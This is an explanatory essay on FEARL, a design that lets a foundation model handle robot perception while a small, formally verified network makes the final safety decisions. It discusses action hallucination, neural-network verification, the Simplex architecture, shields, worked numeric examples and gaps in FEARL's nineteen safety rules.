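# Separating perception from safety decisions in robots run by foundation models, and whether the guarantees survive hallucination

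## Why safety decisions are taken away from the large model

Some robots run on a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The model interprets camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Separating perception from safety decisions leaves that job with the model but gives the final decision on how the robot moves to a much smaller component that engineers can analyse mathematically. This component takes readings from simple sensors, such as a laser rangefinder. The clearest example is FEARL, which Corsi, Kim and Fox presented in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026).

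The case for this design is that large models make mistakes with physical consequences, and that nobody can currently prove they won't.

### When the hallucination is a movement

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a foundation model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how VLAs such as RT-2 and OpenVLA directly output controls, such as a target pose for the robot's hand. One network handles perception, understanding and movement, so a perception error can reach the motors without passing through a separate check.

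In a chatbot, a hallucination is fluent but false text. For robots, *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) defines an action hallucination as an action that would break physical laws or the constraints of the environment, such as pushing the arm through a solid obstacle. A plan hallucination is a sequence of actions that contains such a step or fails to reach the goal. A motor carries out whatever command it receives, so it can't reject a hallucinated action the way a reader can reject a false sentence.

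Robots can also be wrong about what has already happened. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that close the gripper on empty air, carry nothing across the table and open the gripper over the plate, as if they had held the object all along. On a few pick-and-place tasks with altered lighting and backgrounds, 70% of OpenVLA's simulated runs contained at least one such event. For a second model, π0.5, the figure was 40% in simulated kitchens. These rates are for selected tasks and don't measure how often robots hallucinate in general. Lee and colleagues then retrained the models to suppress the internal features that accompany the error. The rates fell to 44% and 22.9%, a real improvement but far too small to support a safety case.

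Other failures look more like memorised behaviour than misperception. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model that had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing still reached for the bottle's usual spot after the experimenters removed it, and still carried out the old task when they replaced the instruction with random letters. The cause hardly matters for safety, because a misread image and a memorised routine both leave the robot acting on a scene that isn't there.

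Soh and Lim give a reason to doubt that more training will cure every hallucination. Suppose a robot can pass a kitchen island on the left or on the right. Many VLAs produce a movement by drawing random noise and passing it through a continuous function, so similar noise gives similar movements. If some noise leads left and some leads right, some of the noise in between must lead into the island. The chance of a bad action is therefore above zero, even if the model has perfect information about the room. A model can avoid this by always taking the same route, or by making a discrete choice of route before the continuous part begins. The theorem therefore covers only a class of architectures, and the probability it guarantees might be tiny, but it shows that some hallucinations come from the architecture and that more data will not remove them.

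### What a proof would have to cover

Corsi and colleagues argue that very demanding applications, such as those requiring "five nines" (99.999%) reliability, would need an infeasible amount of testing. A rough calculation supports this. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one trial in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent trials without a failure. At a minute each, the trials would take roughly 208 days of continuous running, and the result would apply only to conditions like those tested.

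Formal verification aims at something stronger, a statement about every input in a stated range. The verifier receives a network N, a precondition P that describes the inputs of interest, and a postcondition Q on the outputs. In the convention that Corsi and colleagues follow, Q describes the *bad* outcome, and the verifier asks whether

∃x : P(x) ∧ Q(N(x)),

that is, whether any input in the range leads to the bad outcome. If none does, the problem is unsatisfiable ("UNSAT") and the network is safe in that respect. If one does, the verifier hands it back as a counterexample.

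A made-up network shows how this works. It has two inputs, the distance d to the nearest obstacle in metres and the robot's speed v on a scale from 0 to 1. Its single output is

m = 2·ReLU(d − 0.5) + 0.3v − 0.5,

and the robot drives forward whenever m is positive. ReLU is a common building block of neural networks: it returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The rule is that the robot must not drive forward when d is 0.5 or less. Within that range the ReLU term is zero, so m can never exceed 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The rule holds for infinitely many combinations of distance and speed, and the proof took one line. Now change 0.3 to 0.6. At full speed m comes to 0.1, and the verifier has its counterexample: a robot that drives at an obstacle precisely when it is going fastest.

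The proof was short because the precondition switched the only ReLU off. In a larger network, many of these units could be on or off, and each combination gives a different linear formula to check. Twenty undecided units allow up to about a million combinations, and each additional unit doubles that limit. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the difficulty to these units rather than to the range of input values. NP-complete means, roughly, that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out can take exponential time in the worst case. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs flaws in the original proof of NP-completeness and shows that the problem stays hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

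Small networks are easier to verify than foundation models in practice, even though the problem is NP-complete for very simple networks too. Worst cases need not arise, and good tools can finish checking many small networks in seconds or minutes, but each added unit leaves more room for hard cases. Corsi and colleagues put all existing verifiers far below the scale of a modern foundation model. The tools are improving, and some now accept transformers, the architecture behind most foundation models. However, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) records a result from only one competing tool for some of the problems built on vision transformers.

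Even a much faster verifier would need a precondition, and nobody knows how to write one for camera images. For a rangefinder, "an obstacle is closer than half a metre" is a single inequality, but for a camera someone would have to characterise every grid of pixel values that shows a person close in front of the robot, in any clothing and any light. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, encountered this problem with a network from Audi that computes a car's next waypoint from camera images. The usual compromise, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), is to cover small regions around the images in the training set. Such a proof shows that slight changes to those images do no harm, but it does not cover images that resemble none of them.

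Researchers have tried to get around the problem by using a second model to define the inputs. *CAMUS* (2019) proposes including a simulator in the verification problem, so that "a pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws when someone places a pedestrian in the scene. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a network to generate the images. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a separately trained "specification network" decides which images contain a stop sign, and the proof covers those images. All three approaches still depend on the second model being accurate. If the specification network overlooks a stop sign half buried in snow, the proof doesn't cover that image. The 2022 paper calls adequate specification networks essential and recommends training them on different data from the network under test.

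### The older answer: Simplex

Control engineers faced a version of this problem long before VLAs existed. They had complex software that performed well but that they could not fully verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the best-known answer, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system most of the time, and a decision module switches to a simple, trusted controller when the system nears danger.

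A simple backup can be more reliable than several complex versions that vote. The University of Illinois slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which draw on Sha's own, model the probability that software works throughout a mission of length t as e^(−kCt/E), where C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. If kCt/E = 0.1 for a single version, it works with probability 0.90. If the same limited effort is split equally among three versions, each works with probability 0.74, and a majority vote among them works with probability only 0.83. If a tenth of the effort instead goes to a backup with a tenth of the complexity, and the rest to the main program, the probability that at least one of them works is about 0.99. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume independent failures and a flawless switch. The backup also does less, since it keeps the system safe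 and leaves the finer performance to the main program.

Deciding when to switch from the complex controller to the simple one is delicate. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, gives the example of a car three metres from a wall. The car is safe at this instant, but if it is heading for the wall at three metres per second, it will not be safe a second later. The decision module therefore has to check whether obeying the complex controller now would leave the simple one unable to rescue the system later. For an early prototype in which a cart balanced an upright rod, the designers calculated the range of positions and angles from which the rod could still be saved, and set a tighter range inside it. The complex controller kept control only while the rod stayed within the tighter range.

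Simplex is attractive for foundation models because it requires no proof about the complex controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that this controller may be a neural network or even a human pilot. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) include Simplex in their proposal for keeping foundation models out of the trusted core of a machine. But Simplex requires correct information about the system's state. Crenshaw says the prototype could not have kept the rod up if a sensor had been faulty.

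A self-driving car uses a neural network to perceive its surroundings, and the dangerous fault may be the network's failure to detect an obstacle. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore moved the idea from control to perception, pairing the learned perception system with a simpler laser-based obstacle detector whose limits could be analysed.

### Filters and split policies

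People often conflate two different ways of pairing a small trusted component with a foundation model.

In a filter, the large model proposes an action and a separate runtime check, called a shield, accepts or replaces it. Suppose a robot is fetching a cup and a chair stands in its way. The model proposes "forward", the rangefinder reads 20 centimetres, and the shield substitutes a stop or a turn. The check doesn't depend on why the model proposed "forward". If the check is sound, the readings are right and a safe replacement exists, the executed action is safe for any proposal, including a hallucinated one. The drawback is that the replacement may not advance the task, so the robot may stay in front of the chair for a long time.

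In a split policy, the large model gives a small network a short summary of the task, called the context, rather than a proposed action. The small network chooses the action from the context and the sensor readings. In the example of the robot and the chair, the context might encode that the cup is ahead and to the left. The small network combines this with the distances from its sensors and turns left around the chair. Because it has some information about the goal, it can look for an action that is both safe and useful. FEARL is a split policy that uses a shield only in situations the verifier could not confirm as safe.

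Splitting a policy between a large and a small model does not in itself guarantee safety. Grover and colleagues describe NanoVLA, which leaves reasoning to a heavy model and fast control to a light one, but does so for speed. A small network that nobody has verified may drive into a chair as readily as a large one. A split policy also feeds the large model's hallucinations into the component that makes the safety decision, whereas a filter receives them as proposed actions that it can reject. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, point out that safety certification standards prohibit the safety layer from using unverifiable machine-learning output. A split policy appears to break this rule. FEARL addresses the problem by requiring its safety rules to hold for every context the large model could send.

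A robot may mistake an empty gripper for a full one, or a blocked path for a clear one, so its safety guarantees need to hold whatever the large model believes. That is a strong demand, and whether it is enough depends on what the safety rules cover, how thoroughly people can check them, and what the sensors miss.

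## How the two modules are built and joined

In FEARL, the large network is the perception module, which Corsi and colleagues call the Controller, and the small one is the safety module. The context that passes between them is a short list of numbers, the context vector. In symbols,

z = C(image, instruction)

action = S(s, z),

where C is the perception module, S is the safety module and z is the context vector. The remaining input, s, is the safety-sensor state: a few readings with a plain physical meaning, such as distances to obstacles or the robot's position.

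### One decision, step by step

In FEARL's indoor navigation task, a simulated wheeled robot has to drive to one of three coloured regions in a walled arena six metres across. It makes a decision every quarter of a second.

The perception module receives an overhead picture of the arena and an instruction that names one of the regions. The picture has 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, or 196,608 numbers. One version of FEARL uses SmolVLA, a compact VLA that Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues introduced in *SmolVLA* (2025). In that version, the perception module condenses the picture and instruction into 16 numbers. A tanh function then squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1 to produce the context vector.

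A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions across the half-circle in front of the robot, up to three metres. These readings go directly to the safety module, bringing its total to 27 inputs. The inputs pass through two layers of 32 units each, and the network selects one of three actions: turn left, turn right or drive forward. Driving forward moves the robot about six centimetres before the next decision.

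By a rough count, this safety module has about 2,000 adjustable weights. The model behind the perception module has about 256 million.

The safety module is also a simple network, with no attention mechanism and no memory of earlier steps, which suits the available verification tools. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools for checking policies that robots learn by trial and error, and most of those tools handle only simple feed-forward or convolutional networks. The survey lists transformers as an open problem, partly because many tools assume that a network is piecewise linear, and attention isn't. Networks with memory are hard to verify for a different reason, which is that the verifier has to work out which internal memory states can occur.

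The safety module needs the context as well as the safety sensors, because a network that received only 11 distances could avoid walls but couldn't tell whether to head for the red region or the blue one. The context carries that information, so it also carries the large model's mistakes.

Suppose the rangefinder reads 15 centimetres straight ahead, while the context wrongly places the robot in the middle of an empty floor. Both inputs enter the same first layer, and the architecture gives the rangefinder no priority. Training will usually produce a network that responds to the short distance, but an ordinary VLA can already offer that level of reliability. FEARL's safety rules must therefore hold for every context, true or false.

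### Why the context needs a bound

The earlier made-up network can show what could go wrong without a bound. Keep d as the distance to the nearest obstacle, put a context number c in place of the speed, and let the robot drive forward whenever

m = 2·ReLU(d − 0.5) + 0.3c − 0.5

is positive. When d is 0.5 or less, the ReLU term is zero and m = 0.3c − 0.5. If c stays between −1 and 1, m can't exceed −0.2, so the robot never drives forward that close to an obstacle, whatever the large model sends. If c could be any number, a value of 2 would make m positive and send the robot into the obstacle.

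The context still affects the robot's action when there is enough room. At 0.7 metres, m = 0.3c − 0.1, so the robot drives forward if c is above one third and holds back otherwise. A split policy needs this behaviour, in which the context influences the choice among safe actions but can't force an unsafe one.

The verifier also needs a finite region to search. FEARL extends ε-ProVe, a verifier introduced in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023). ε-ProVe draws random points from a box of inputs and splits the box whenever some points turn out safe and others unsafe. It cannot draw points evenly from a box with infinitely long sides. The internal features of a foundation model lack the natural limits of sensor readings, which are bounded by things like a rangefinder's maximum range or an arena's walls.

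An engineer could instead run the perception module on a million images and use the smallest and largest values recorded for each feature as the box. The guarantee would then depend on no future image producing a value outside that range, which an unfamiliar image might do. Tanh avoids this assumption. It turns 0.5 into about 0.46 and 3 into about 0.995, and even an input of a million gives no more than 1. The limit holds for any image and any instruction, even if someone tampered with the large model. The one exception is a software error value such as "not a number", which tanh passes through, so a careful implementation would have to catch it separately.

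Clipping values to the range −1 to 1 would satisfy the verifier just as well. Tanh has an advantage in training because its slope is never zero, so corrections to the safety module's choices can also reach the perception module. Clipping blocks those corrections whenever a value lies outside the limits.

Bounding the context c gives a verifier a region it can search, but it doesn't make the safety module safe. With a weight of 0.6 on c, an allowed context of 1 would still send the robot into the obstacle. Training has to produce a safety module in which the context has little influence near obstacles.

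The perception module can be retrained or replaced without invalidating the verifier's result, provided that the safety module and the tanh stay the same, because the result concerns the safety module and covers every value in the box. This follows from the logic, though Corsi and colleagues don't test it at length. Whether the robot would still reach its goal depends on whether the new model encodes the task in the way the old one did.

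### Four versions of the same interface

Corsi and colleagues built four versions, which differ in the robot, the large model, the context and the training. Several of the labels need explaining:

- BERT is a language model that encodes text, and a ViT (vision transformer) encodes images.
- PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a form of reinforcement learning: the robot acts, receives rewards and penalties, and the algorithm adjusts the network in small steps.
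- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a model's original weights and trains small additional matrices, which makes it cheap to adapt a large model.
- DAgger trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" in the situations that the student itself gets into.

| Version | Safety-sensor state | Context vector | Perception module | Training | Success, no shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
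| Playground | 2 numbers: position | 64 numbers, learned | BERT and ViT | PPO with LoRA | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor, custom | 11 numbers: distances | 12 numbers, hand-designed | Language model and ViT | Supervised training, then PPO | 73.1% | 1.3% |
| Indoor, SmolVLA | 11 numbers: distances | 16 numbers, learned | SmolVLA backbone | PPO with LoRA | 80.1% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor | 3 numbers: position and heading | 128 numbers, learned | ViT | PPO for a teacher, then DAgger | 89.6% | 1.6% |

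In Playground, the simplest environment, a disc moves up, down, left or right in a flat square arena and has to reach a red, green or blue circle. The instructions come in ten phrasings per circle, such as "Head to the red circle with a number zero inside." PPO trains the two modules together, so the 64 context numbers come to encode whatever helps the disc collect rewards, without anyone assigning their meanings.

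In the custom indoor version, by contrast, the designers gave each of the 12 numbers a meaning: three indicate which region is the target, six give the positions of the three regions, two give the robot's own position and one gives its heading. The language model learned to identify the target by training on instructions with known answers, and the ViT learned to read positions by training on pictures labelled by the simulator. PPO then trained the safety module on contexts whose form was already fixed.

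Hallucinations are easier to spot in a hand-designed context than in a learned one. An observer can see that a hand-designed context indicates the blue region when the instruction named the red one, or that it places the robot somewhere it isn't. Nobody can look at the 64 numbers in a learned context and tell whether they are false. This doesn't affect the verifier, which covers every value of both kinds of context. But a learned context makes it harder for an engineer to find out why the robot drove to the wrong place, or to add a monitor that catches false contexts as they occur.

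The SmolVLA version tests whether an existing model can fit the interface. In the original SmolVLA, a vision-language model processes the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, then passes features to an "action expert", a second network that generates movements. The main model has 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert. FEARL takes the features just before the action head and reduces them to 16 numbers with a small adapter network, and the safety module then chooses the action.

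This also changes how often the robot checks its surroundings. Shukor and colleagues had the action expert produce 50 actions at a time, and in their real-world tests the robot carried out all 50 before taking a new observation. FEARL's safety module picks one action at a time, using updated distances each time.

It is unclear how much of SmolVLA's robot training remains in the perception module. Shukor and colleagues trained only the action expert on robot data and kept the vision-language model frozen. Corsi and colleagues describe their perception module as the 256-million-parameter vision-language backbone plus the adapter, which suggests that they left out the action expert. If so, they lost almost everything SmolVLA had learned from robots. The experiment would still show that a pretrained vision-language model can feed the safety module, but it would be much weaker evidence on whether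 a VLA's existing motor skills can still work after the split.

The outdoor version runs a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2, in a 16-metre square. It receives a target number rather than an instruction in words, so it doesn't test language at all. Corsi and colleagues first trained a small teacher that had the robot's exact position and the target's location as inputs. The full policy then learned from the teacher through DAgger. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by a group called the AEI Team, explains the reason for DAgger: a network that only copies good demonstrations has never practised recovering from its own errors, and those errors compound. (The configuration table in the FEARL paper lists two sensor numbers for this task, but the safety rules use three.)

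The outdoor robot also has a third network, a walking policy. The safety module makes the final choice of "forward", "backward" or a turn, and the walking policy converts that choice into joint movements, with 25 updates over half a second. The walking policy is also trained, but the verification does not cover it. Corsi and colleagues assume that it reliably completes the movement.

### What the unshielded results show

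The success and violation rates in the table are simulation results averaged over three random seeds, and they describe the policies before any runtime shield can correct them. The rates support Corsi and colleagues' argument from them that the divided policy can still learn its tasks. This matters because a robot that never moves would be safe but useless.

The results support finer comparisons less well. Corsi and colleagues report 100 evaluation episodes. If that means 100 for each seed, the custom version's violation rate of 1.3% amounts to about four runs in 300, and its true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 3.4%. The SmolVLA version's 2.7% lies inside that range, so the results don't establish that it is more dangerous than the custom version. Playground's observed rate of zero would also be compatible with a true rate of 1%.

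Most of the failed runs seem to have run out of time. An indoor run ends when the robot reaches the goal, collides or has taken 500 steps, which is a little over two minutes. If every violation ended its run, about 26% of the custom version's runs and 17% of the SmolVLA version's timed out. That might be tolerable in a warehouse, but it is a poor result in a nearly empty room with three possible destinations.

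The indoor rewards may also have encouraged some of the collisions. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, a collision subtracted 0.2 and each step subtracted 0.01, so a collision lost about as many points as 20 steps, or five seconds, of delay. A policy with little prospect of reaching the goal would lose fewer points by crashing early than by wandering until time ran out. The paper doesn't establish that the networks learned to do this. But a heavier collision penalty might have lowered the violation rates without any shield, so these rates may not be the best that training alone could achieve.

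The larger gap in the evidence is that Corsi and colleagues didn't train one large model to do the whole job under the same conditions, so nobody knows how much the split lowers performance. It can't have lowered the success rate in Playground, where the split system reached 100%. Indoors, success fell 20 to 27 percentage points short of 100%, which might be due to squeezing the task into a dozen or so numbers, the tiny safety module, the rewards or poor perception. Comparing the two indoor versions can't identify the cause, because they differ in the large model, the type of context and the training.

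The AEI Team's survey recommends keeping the backbone, action policy, observations and amount of computing fixed when testing whether a safety component improves results. The same controls would help measure any performance lost by separating the modules. For FEARL, the natural comparison is an undivided model with the same backbone, pictures, instructions and training time, but with an action head that can use all of the backbone's features. This model should also receive the 11 distances, since otherwise it might collide more often merely because it had worse sensors. A second experiment could vary the length of the context vector, say from 4 to 64 numbers, to see whether success improves.

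The answer is unclear because a narrow context discards information but also gives the safety module less to process, and direct input from the rangefinder may make obstacle avoidance easier to learn. No independent group appears to have replicated FEARL or published the missing comparison.

### Other ways to divide the work

FEARL's division resembles those in some current robot models. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) sorts VLAs by architecture. Monolithic models such as OpenVLA use one network from observation to action. Dual-system models such as GR00T N1 pass learned features from a slow vision-language model to a fast action module, and the two are trained jointly. Hierarchical models pass human-readable output, such as a subtask in words or a path drawn on the image, to a separately trained controller. FEARL's SmolVLA version is close to a dual-system model,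 and its custom indoor version is close to a hierarchical one.

FEARL's lower network, the safety module, takes no camera images, so a rule about distances is enough to define the cases that a verifier must check. In Kadam and Parsa's general formula for hierarchical models, the lower policy takes images as well as the message from the upper level, which brings back the problem of describing every dangerous image to the verifier.

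*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also argues for modular protection that extends beyond physical constraints. Two other systems from 2026 place the boundary elsewhere, which exposes different weaknesses.

*Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning* (Tankersley, Amiri Golilarz and Korivand, 2026) restricts the large models to symbols. The planner may name the object to pick up, the place to put it and the objects to avoid. A validator rejects any plan that contains coordinates, gripper widths or waypoints, and conventional software computes those from depth measurements. If the planner lists a cup as something to avoid, the software calculates how much space to keep clear around it. This protects the robot from hallucinated measurements, but if the planner omits the cup, the robot can still lose the extra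 margin around it.

In simulation, this system completed 37 of 40 trials, against 4 of 40 for the baseline. The baseline also divided authority and lacked only the local vision-language model's help, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the division. Tankersley and colleagues, like the FEARL paper, leave open how well an undivided system would have done.

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the large model a more ambitious task. A language-model agent specifies which movements would be valid in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A solver with no AI model in it then searches for a suitable movement, and a verifier checks the result before the robot moves. The agent expresses uncertain quantities as intervals. For example, it might put a cup's mass between 0.32 and 0.40 kilograms, and a certified movement has to work for every mass in that range.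 On a real robot arm, LEAP completed 13 of 15 attempts at tasks with a tennis ball, a baseball and a golf ball, while GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, completed 5 of 15.

LEAP can express constraints that FEARL's safety rules can't, such as whether a grip has enough friction to hold a full cup. However, the large model supplies both the constraints and the intervals, and Fan and colleagues state that a certificate doesn't establish that the real scene lies within those intervals. If the agent gets a mug's position wrong, the verifier can correctly certify a grasp for the wrong position, and if the agent leaves out a constraint, the verifier can't check it. In FEARL, people write the safety rules in advance, using readings that don't come from the large model. A false context can still send the robot to the wrong region, but it can't alter the rule or the rangefinder's distance reading.

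## The rule that must hold whatever the context says

A safety rule in FEARL pairs a region R of the safety-sensor state with the actions that would be unsafe there. Indoors, R might contain every set of distances in which something stands close in front of the robot, and the only unsafe action might be "forward". Written out, the rule is

if s ∈ R, then for every z ∈ [−1, 1]^d, S(s, z) ∉ U(R),

where d is the length of the context vector, S(s, z) is the action that the safety module chooses, and U(R) is the set of actions that are unsafe in R.

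### Why a hallucination can't break the rule

If the perception module mistakes a chair for open floor, the context it sends is false but is still a list of d numbers between −1 and 1. The rule covers every such list, including the one the module would have sent if it had recognised the chair and the one an attacker would pick to cause a crash. Proving the rule therefore requires no assumption about the large model's accuracy and no estimate of how often it hallucinates. The context can also change completely from one decision to the next, because the rule applies to each decision separately.

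A counterexample to the rule consists of a sensor state in R and a context that leads the safety module to an unsafe action in that state. The rule assumes that s is correct, so it does not protect against a faulty rangefinder.

The guarantee also depends on what "chooses" means. The safety module outputs a probability for each action, and for robots with a fixed list of actions, Corsi and colleagues apply the rule to the most probable one. The guarantee then holds only if the robot always takes that action. A robot that drew its action at random from the probabilities might still drive forward one time in twenty, even with the rule proved. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) likewise treated networks that learn to act at random as if they always took the most probable action. They noted that their method could detect a possible violation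 but not estimate how likely it was.

The rule's logical form is older than FEARL. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) studied a wheeled robot whose network received 11 laser distances and two numbers for its target's position. One of their rules forbade driving forward when the central distance was very short, for any values of the other ten distances and any target position. FEARL replaces the two target numbers with a vector from a foundation model. The verifier still allows any value for that vector, which now contains whatever the foundation model got right or wrong about the scene.

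Other researchers keep some assumption about perception. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, analysed an autonomous aircraft without its perception network and computed the weakest conditions that the network's outputs must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. Someone then has to show that the real network meets those conditions, or monitor it in operation. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) replaces the perception network with a table that gives the probability of each output for each true state of the system. The resulting probability of safety is only as accurate as the table, and it no longer applies if, for example, the lighting changes and the network starts to make different mistakes.

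FEARL avoids both kinds of assumption, but this imposes two requirements. People must be able to write the rule using the safety sensors alone. The safety module must also obey the rule even for contexts that the perception module would never send, such as one in the hand-designed indoor version that marks all three regions as the target at once. A verifier could reject a safety module because it fails on such a context, even though the robot would never encounter it.

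### A worked example

Let a single distance s, in metres, and a single context number z decide between Forward and Turn. The safety module gives each action a score and picks the higher one. Its score for Forward minus its score for Turn is

m = 2s − 1 + 0.5z,

and the rule forbids Forward when s is 0.2 or less. Since m grows with both s and z, its largest value in the dangerous region occurs at s = 0.2 and z = 1, where it is 0.4 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.1. Turn wins even there, so the rule holds for every context.

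Between 0.25 and 0.75 metres, the context decides which action wins.

If the weight on z rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the rule fails, because the largest value of m in the dangerous region becomes 0.4 − 1 + 0.8 = +0.2. At a distance of 0.2 metres, the robot drives forward once z exceeds 0.75. At z = 1, it drives forward from any distance above 0.1 metres. On a graph of s against z, the inputs that break the rule form a right triangle with legs of 0.1 and 0.25 and an area of 0.0125. The dangerous region is a rectangle with an area of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so about 3.1% of it breaks the rule.

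The chance of an accident may differ from 3.1%, because that figure counts every context equally and a real perception module sends some contexts more often than others. If the module sends a z of 1 whenever it classifies the floor as clear, then each time that classification is wrong, half of the dangerous distances lead to a forward step. If z stayed below 0.75 throughout a test programme, the testers would see no failures, however long the programme ran.

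Failures of this kind are common in real networks that look safe in tests. Amir and colleagues trained 780 small navigation networks, each of which succeeded in at least 96% of its training runs. They checked whether each network obeyed three rules that forbid driving forward into a nearby obstacle, allowing the target to be almost anywhere. 752 of the 780 broke at least one rule, even though they counted a violation only when Forward outscored the other actions by a clear margin. PPO, the algorithm that trained most of FEARL's safety modules, did best, but 236 of its 260 networks still broke a rule.

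In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) selected the five best of more than 250 networks for a simpler navigation task. None collided in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found inputs that made each of them move into a wall. A rule that must hold in every context is therefore much harder to satisfy than a set of random trials, and ordinary training rarely satisfies it.

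### FEARL's nineteen rules

Corsi and colleagues wrote four rules for Playground, five for the indoor task and ten for the outdoor task. All concern distances, positions and headings. None depends on what an object is, so the rules cannot cover a hazard such as a glass near a table edge.

The Playground rules keep the disc away from the edges of the arena. The disc's position is a pair of numbers between 0 and 1, and one of the rules in full is

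s_x ∈ [0.9, 1] ⇒ not Right, for every z ∈ [−1, 1]^64.

The other three do the same for Left, Up and Down. Each step covers about 1% of the arena's width, so the disc has a margin of roughly ten steps.

The indoor rules use the 11 rangefinder distances, numbered from left to right. The rays are 18 degrees apart, and ray 6 points straight ahead.

| Rule | Rays with a limit of 0.2 m | Direction of those rays | Forbidden actions |
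|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 54° to 90° left | Turn left, forward |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 18° to 36° left | Turn left, forward |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 | Within 18° of straight ahead | Forward |
| 4 | 7, 8 | 18° to 36° right | Turn right, forward |
| 5 | 9, 10, 11 | 54° to 90° right | Turn right, forward |

Rule 3 forbids Forward when s₅, s₆ and s₇ all lie in [0, 0.2], whatever the other eight distances and the context are. It allows both turns, so the large model can still influence which way the robot goes around the obstacle.

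Outdoors, the rules apply within two metres of a wall. The robot must not walk forward if it faces the wall to within 45 degrees, or backward if it faces away from the wall to within 45 degrees. For the wall at the low end of the x axis, the rule against backing into it is

s_x ∈ [0, 0.125] and s_ψ ∈ [0.375, 0.625] ⇒ not Backward, for every z ∈ [−1, 1]^128,

where s_ψ is the heading, rescaled so that a full circle runs from 0 to 1. Four walls and two actions would make eight rules. There are ten because the heading scale jumps from 1 back to 0 in the middle of one of the ranges, which splits two of the rules in half. The rules never restrict turning, so the outdoor robot always has a permitted action.

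### What the rules leave out

The indoor table can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the notation describes a box, a region in which every listed distance lies within its own limits, so rule 3 applies only when rays 5, 6 and 7 all measure 0.2 metres or less. Corsi and colleagues don't discuss the consequences, but simple geometry shows them. If a chair leg three centimetres wide stands ten centimetres straight ahead of the rangefinder, only ray 6 hits it, because the neighbouring rays pass more than three centimetres to either side of its centre. Ray 6 appears in no other rule, so the safety module may choose Forward without breaking any of the five rules. To trigger rule 3 from 0.2 metres away, an object would have to be about 12 centimetres wide.

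Corsi and colleagues may instead have meant that one short distance is enough to forbid an action. That would catch the chair leg but also forbid more actions in tight spaces, and it could more often leave the robot with no permitted action.

Earlier rules from overlapping groups of researchers did react to a single ray. The rule from Marchesini and colleagues needs only the central distance to be short, so it would forbid driving at the chair leg. Amir and colleagues also used one ray per rule. Their rangefinder sat at the centre of the robot, where it could never read less than 13.5 centimetres, and a forward step covered 5 centimetres, so they set the limit at 18.5 centimetres. But their rules applied only when all the other rays were clear, because the researchers wanted to catch robots that drove into an obstacle despite having an obvious way out. FEARL's rules allow any value for the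 rays they don't list, so they also cover cluttered surroundings. A better indoor rule would combine the two approaches and apply whenever one ray is short, whatever the values of the others.

The outdoor rules have a gap under any reading of the notation. Suppose the robot is two metres from one wall, far from the other three, and heading 46 degrees away from straight at the near one. The rule against walking forward stops at 45 degrees, so Forward is allowed. If the robot's top speed is one metre per second, each half-second decision brings it about 35 centimetres closer, and it reaches the wall after six decisions. This happens even though the sensors are accurate and the safety module obeys all ten rules, whatever contexts it receives. This, too, is a deduction from the published table; Corsi and colleagues don't report it. Widening each range from 45 to 90 degrees would easily close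 the gap, because it would forbid every step that moves the robot outward at all. The robot could still turn, but it would have to turn more often when walking along a wall.

In Playground, the reward function penalises both hitting an obstacle and leaving the arena, but all four rules concern only the edges. The safety module receives only the disc's position and the context, so it has no direct measurement of obstacles. A rule could cover fixed obstacles by listing the positions next to them, but the module would need another sensor to handle moving ones.

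If every combination of sensor readings counts equally, the tables imply that at least one rule applies in 36% of Playground's sensor space and 25% of the outdoor one. Indoors, the share is about 1% if all the listed rays must be short, and about 53% if one is enough. Real rooms don't produce all combinations equally often, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a robot meets a rule. But where no rule applies, every action counts as safe by default, so a large certified share of the *whole* input space could partly reflect how little the rules require.

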